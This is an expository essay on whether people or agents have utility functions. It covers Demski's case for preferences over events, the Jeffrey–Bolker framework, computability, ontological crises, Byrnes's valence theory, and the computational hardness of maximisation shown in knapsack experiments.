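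Her brain calculates the function using only her beliefs, but the function can still be about the world outside her head. Thoughts can be about things outside the head, as her belief that Everest is the highest mountain is about Everest. When she considers the rescue, she applies the function to a description of a world in which her son is safe, and she wants the world to fit that description. If the letters said he was safe when he wasn't, she would be content, but she wouldn't have what she wanted.

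A utility function over states of the world can be very small. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions someone whose only basic desire is that a certain person in India is happy. Her function needs only two numbers, one for the worlds where that person is happy and one for the rest. Its size depends on how many things she cares about rather than how many things exist. However, the two numbers don't include a way to recognise happiness.

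In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski shows how demanding this recognition could be. If a world is a complete physical description, a utility function that depends on beauty or consciousness must include a way to detect them from a description of quarks.

### Preferences over events

Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a more or less complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's utility function gives each world a number. The function is also supposed to be computable, meaning that a program could calculate the number to any desired accuracy in finite time.

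Demski proposes that an agent needs preferences only over events, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "my brother will recover", and never has to describe a complete world or give it a utility. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions", perhaps even at the level of neurons. He offers no experiments to support this.

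The mathematics comes from Jeffrey and Bolker. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) introduces their framework with the example of a swim with friends. How good the swim would be depends partly on the chance of getting cramp, and how bad the cramp would be depends on the chance of drowning. Bolker assumed that we can keep dividing every proposition into more specific ones forever, so we never reach a complete world whose utility is independent of the agent's beliefs.

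The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of all propositions except the impossible one. Her ranking must also be continuous, in a technical sense, and meet two further conditions:

- Averaging: if A and B can't both be true and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" comes between them.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", the same must hold when we replace C with any other proposition. (No two of the propositions can be true together.)

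Impartiality makes sense as a test of whether A and B are equally likely. Suppose A and B are both worth 10 and C is worth 0. If all three each have a probability of 0.2, "A or C" and "B or C" are both worth 5. If B has a probability of 0.3 instead, "B or C" is worth 6.

Bolker proved that any preferences meeting these conditions fit some combination of probabilities and utilities related by Jeffrey's desirability axiom. But they always fit more than one combination, and these combinations differ in more than the unit and zero point of utility. The table shows two combinations that fit the same preferences about tomorrow's post.

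| Proposition | Probability | Utility | Other probability | Other utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| No news | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad news | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |
| Good news or no news | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.57 |
| Bad news or no news | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.625 | −0.8 |

To get from the first version to the second, we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + ¼U, where U is its utility, and divide U by the same factor. This works as long as 1 + ¼U is positive for every proposition, including more detailed ones. The ranking doesn't change, but the distances do. Good news and bad news are equally far from no news in the first version, while in the second, bad news is three times as far from no news as good news is. Preferences between propositions therefore don't fix the ratios between differences in utility, which means these utilities don't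 even form an interval scale.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem determines utilities more tightly because it uses preferences between gambles in which any outcome can have any probability. Broome points out that such gambles may be physically impossible. For example, nobody can arrange for tomorrow's weather to be fine if a coin lands heads. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, each proposition keeps the probability the agent gives it, so there are fewer comparisons for working out her utilities.

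There is an exception if her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then only 0 can replace ¼, because with any other fraction, 1 plus that fraction of U would be negative for some proposition. This leaves only the unit and zero point of her utility scale arbitrary. But Broome found no intuitive way to tell from a person's preferences whether her utilities are unlimited.

### Savage's theory and Jeffrey's

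*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) compares the Jeffrey–Bolker framework with Savage's theory. Savage starts with states outside the agent's control and possible consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the agent must rank every possible assignment. This includes an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if she thinks no act could do this.

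Herrmann and colleagues propose that a theory should cover everything the agent can think about, including her own actions, and leave out whatever she considers impossible. They argue that Savage's theory does neither, because it doesn't assign probabilities to acts and it includes impossible ones. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other. One reader replied that Savage's theory could also cover the agent's own actions if we stretched the definitions of "state" and "act". Herrmann and colleagues call the Jeffrey–Bolker framework a useful starting point for describing an agent who is part of the world she reasons about, not a complete solution.

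The framework has a serious drawback for a brain because there are many more events than worlds. Any set of states counts as an event, so 30 features give 2 to the power of 2³⁰ events, a number with over 300 million digits. In its standard form, the framework requires a complete and consistent ranking of them all, so dropping complete worlds doesn't make the function smaller. But the agent can now evaluate a swim tomorrow without first describing the rest of the universe. Demski acknowledges that keeping such evaluations consistent can be very difficult, and that the expectations in people's neurons would not obey the axioms.

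### The button that nobody may ever press

Demski objects to computability with the example of an agent who gets 10 units of utility if she ever presses a certain button and −10 if she never does. To find the utility of a world, a program would search the world's history day by day and output 10 if it found a press. If it found none in the first million days, it still couldn't output −10, because she might press the button later. The same is true however long the program searches, so the function is not computable.

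An agent who evaluates events needs only a probability that she will ever press the button, so she doesn't have to search the whole history. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.1 that she will never press it, 0.45 that she will press it on the first day, 0.225 on the second, and so on, halving each day.

| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
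| 0 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −2.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −9.8 |

She can calculate each row easily, although no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. (As Demski says, she would really press the button straight away, since this gives her 10 for certain.)

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, replies in a review below Demski's essay that his method works only if the probabilities are convenient. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can simulate as many days as we like, but no program can compute the probability that the machine will ever press the button. Doing so would require working out which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that. An agent who evaluates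 events would then be no better off than one who evaluates worlds. Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones first.

Demski's preferred theory uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims. Such an agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't let someone easily exploit it through bets. He concedes that in harder versions of the problem, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing it would eventually press it. He adds that we might strongly object if a system we built did this.

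The button example is less of a problem for people, because their lives end. Someone who cares only about whether she presses it in her lifetime has finitely many days to check. The difficulty returns if she cares about something with no deadline, such as whether humanity will ever die out. In a later comment, Demski said he had made the opposing view more extreme than necessary by including computability. His case for defining utility on events doesn't depend on computability.

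### When the picture of the world changes

Kosoy agrees with Demski about another problem, which she calls an ontological crisis. An agent may state its values in terms of a theory of the world that it later replaces. If its utility function covered physical configurations, every major discovery in physics would change the function's inputs, and the agent would have to work out how its old values applied to the new inputs.

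People who value their friends don't have this difficulty when they learn about quarks, because they can still recognise their friends. But everyday concepts can also fail to cover new cases. Before ventilators, a doctor who wanted her patients to live could use heartbeat and breathing to tell whether they were alive. Now a ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. If the only input to the doctor's utility function was "alive", she can't use it to value this case. She has to decide whether she valued the heartbeat itself or the conscious life that normally went with it.

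Demski's approach lets an agent value friends and tables directly, without first describing them in terms of physics. Kosoy thinks this only hints at a solution, because a full one would also specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how to revise their desirability after new observations. She says that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, solves the problem and keeps the utility function, although it replaces ordinary expected values with a different kind and has other limitations. If she is right, an agent can keep a utility function when its theory of the world changes, but this doesn't show that brains handle such changes this way.

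### Scoring the current thought

In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain assigns a score, which he calls "valence", to the thought a person is having rather than to a whole state of the world. Suppose someone thinks "I could open the window". If the thought has positive valence, it persists, and she may get up and open the window. If the valence is negative, her brain drops the thought and generates another, partly at random.

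On this account, the score comes partly from what the brain has learned from past rewards about which ideas tend to turn out well, and partly from inborn drives, which make pain count against a thought and eating when hungry count in its favour. The idea of walking to a shop to buy sweets can have positive valence for a hungry person because it includes the sweets as well as the walk, so she can plan ahead without picturing a whole future world.

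Byrnes also distinguishes real valence from imagined valence. Someone can imagine being furious while she is only slightly annoyed. A woman who has just drunk four glasses of water can imagine being thirsty tomorrow and know that she would want a drink, although the thought of drinking now doesn't appeal to her. The distinction could help explain how a person can know she values something without actively desiring it.

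Valence belongs to a thought, not to an action or a situation. Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes the idea of going to the gym when she thinks of keeping her New Year's resolution, and dislikes it when she thinks of the loud, cold, smelly gym. Suppose the two thoughts score +3 and −2. If she knows that the trip would involve both the resolution and the noise, both thoughts are about the same set of world states. Both a utility function and Jeffrey's desirability would have to give the trip the same value under either description.

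Someone who believes in a stable utility function could say that each thought captures only part of the trip's value to the person considering it, and that the full value is 3 − 2 = 1. She might arrive at this number if she considered everything at once. But Byrnes's account doesn't guarantee that she will, so what she does can depend on which thought she has.

Byrnes supports his account mainly with everyday examples. People expect a ball to bounce, choose a different ball if it doesn't, and avoid dropping one on their foot again after it hurts. These examples show that people predict, plan and learn from pain, which many other theories also accept, but not that a single signal decides whether each thought persists. Byrnes presents the single signal as his own claim, and says he is guessing that it descends from one that steered tiny wormlike animals 600 million years ago.

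Byrnes also says it should seem almost a tautology that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does something unpleasant, he infers that some aspect of it must have motivated her, perhaps the idea of getting it over with. This clarifies what he means by "valence", but ordinary behaviour then can't count as evidence for it. Researchers would have to measure the signal separately and then show that changing it makes people keep or drop a plan. The rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they needed salt fit the part of his account about bodily needs, but that experiment tested a cue for one substance, not the scoring of thoughts in general.

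### The cost of finding the best option

A person with a short and stable rule for utility may still be unable to find the state that scores highest. Bossaerts and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of choosing items with the highest total value to pack in a backpack that can hold a total weight of 265.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
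| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The utility function here is additive and needs only ten numbers. An obvious method is to keep adding the item with the most value for its weight. This selects A, B, C, D and E, for a total value of 322, and leaves no room for any other item. The best choice is B, E and H, which weigh exactly 265 and have a total value of 375.

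This is an example of the knapsack problem, which computer scientists classify as NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With ten items, one can check all 1,024 combinations, but with 30 there are over a billion.

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems on a computer, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. Participants found the best combination in only 37.4 per cent of attempts, though random search would have found it in about 10 per cent. But their answers averaged 97.4 per cent of the highest possible value, compared with 85.3 per cent for a randomly filled knapsack.

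People did worse on problems that are harder for a computer. The researchers measured difficulty by how many items someone has to choose by trial and error before the obvious method fills the rest of the backpack correctly. The number is three in the example above. Bossaerts and colleagues report that about 77 per cent of participants found the best combination when the number was zero, and about 7 per cent when it was four.

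Bossaerts and colleagues reject the defence, often made by economists, that people only behave *as if* they maximised utility, so it doesn't matter whether a brain could do the calculation. A person whose choices always match the solutions to a problem must somehow have solved it, which she can't do if the problem is too hard. This is a good argument against exact maximisation, but people could still come close, as the participants usually did. Bossaerts and colleagues also note that NP-hard problems can have easy cases, and that researchers know little about how hard everyday decisions usually are.

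The argument causes more trouble for the constructive reading of utility than for the realist one. A realist can say that the person who packs A to E values the backpack with B, E and H more but failed to find it. If utility only summarises the preferences her choices reveal, her choice seems to show that she prefers the worse backpack. To call that choice a mistake, we need other evidence of her values, such as which backpack she chooses when she sees the two side by side.

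Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, gave a version of the task to two monkeys. Each trial showed five pictures that stood for different amounts of juice. A monkey received the total of the pictures it touched, or nothing if the total went over 0.8 ml. The monkeys did better than chance on nearly all of the 462 combinations of pictures. On harder combinations they got less of the juice available, and a model in which they settled for a good enough amount fitted their choices better than it did on easy ones.

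These monkeys had to add up only a few amounts of the same good. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues more generally that even ideally rational agents with perfect information would often be unable to do the computations that classical economics assumes they can do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Camara's 2022 result that agents can quickly work out consistent choices for some simple kinds of utility function. For a large class of others, an agent with limited time must either get close to the highest utility but make some choices that break the axioms of rationality, or obey the axioms but fall well short of what its original utility function recommends.
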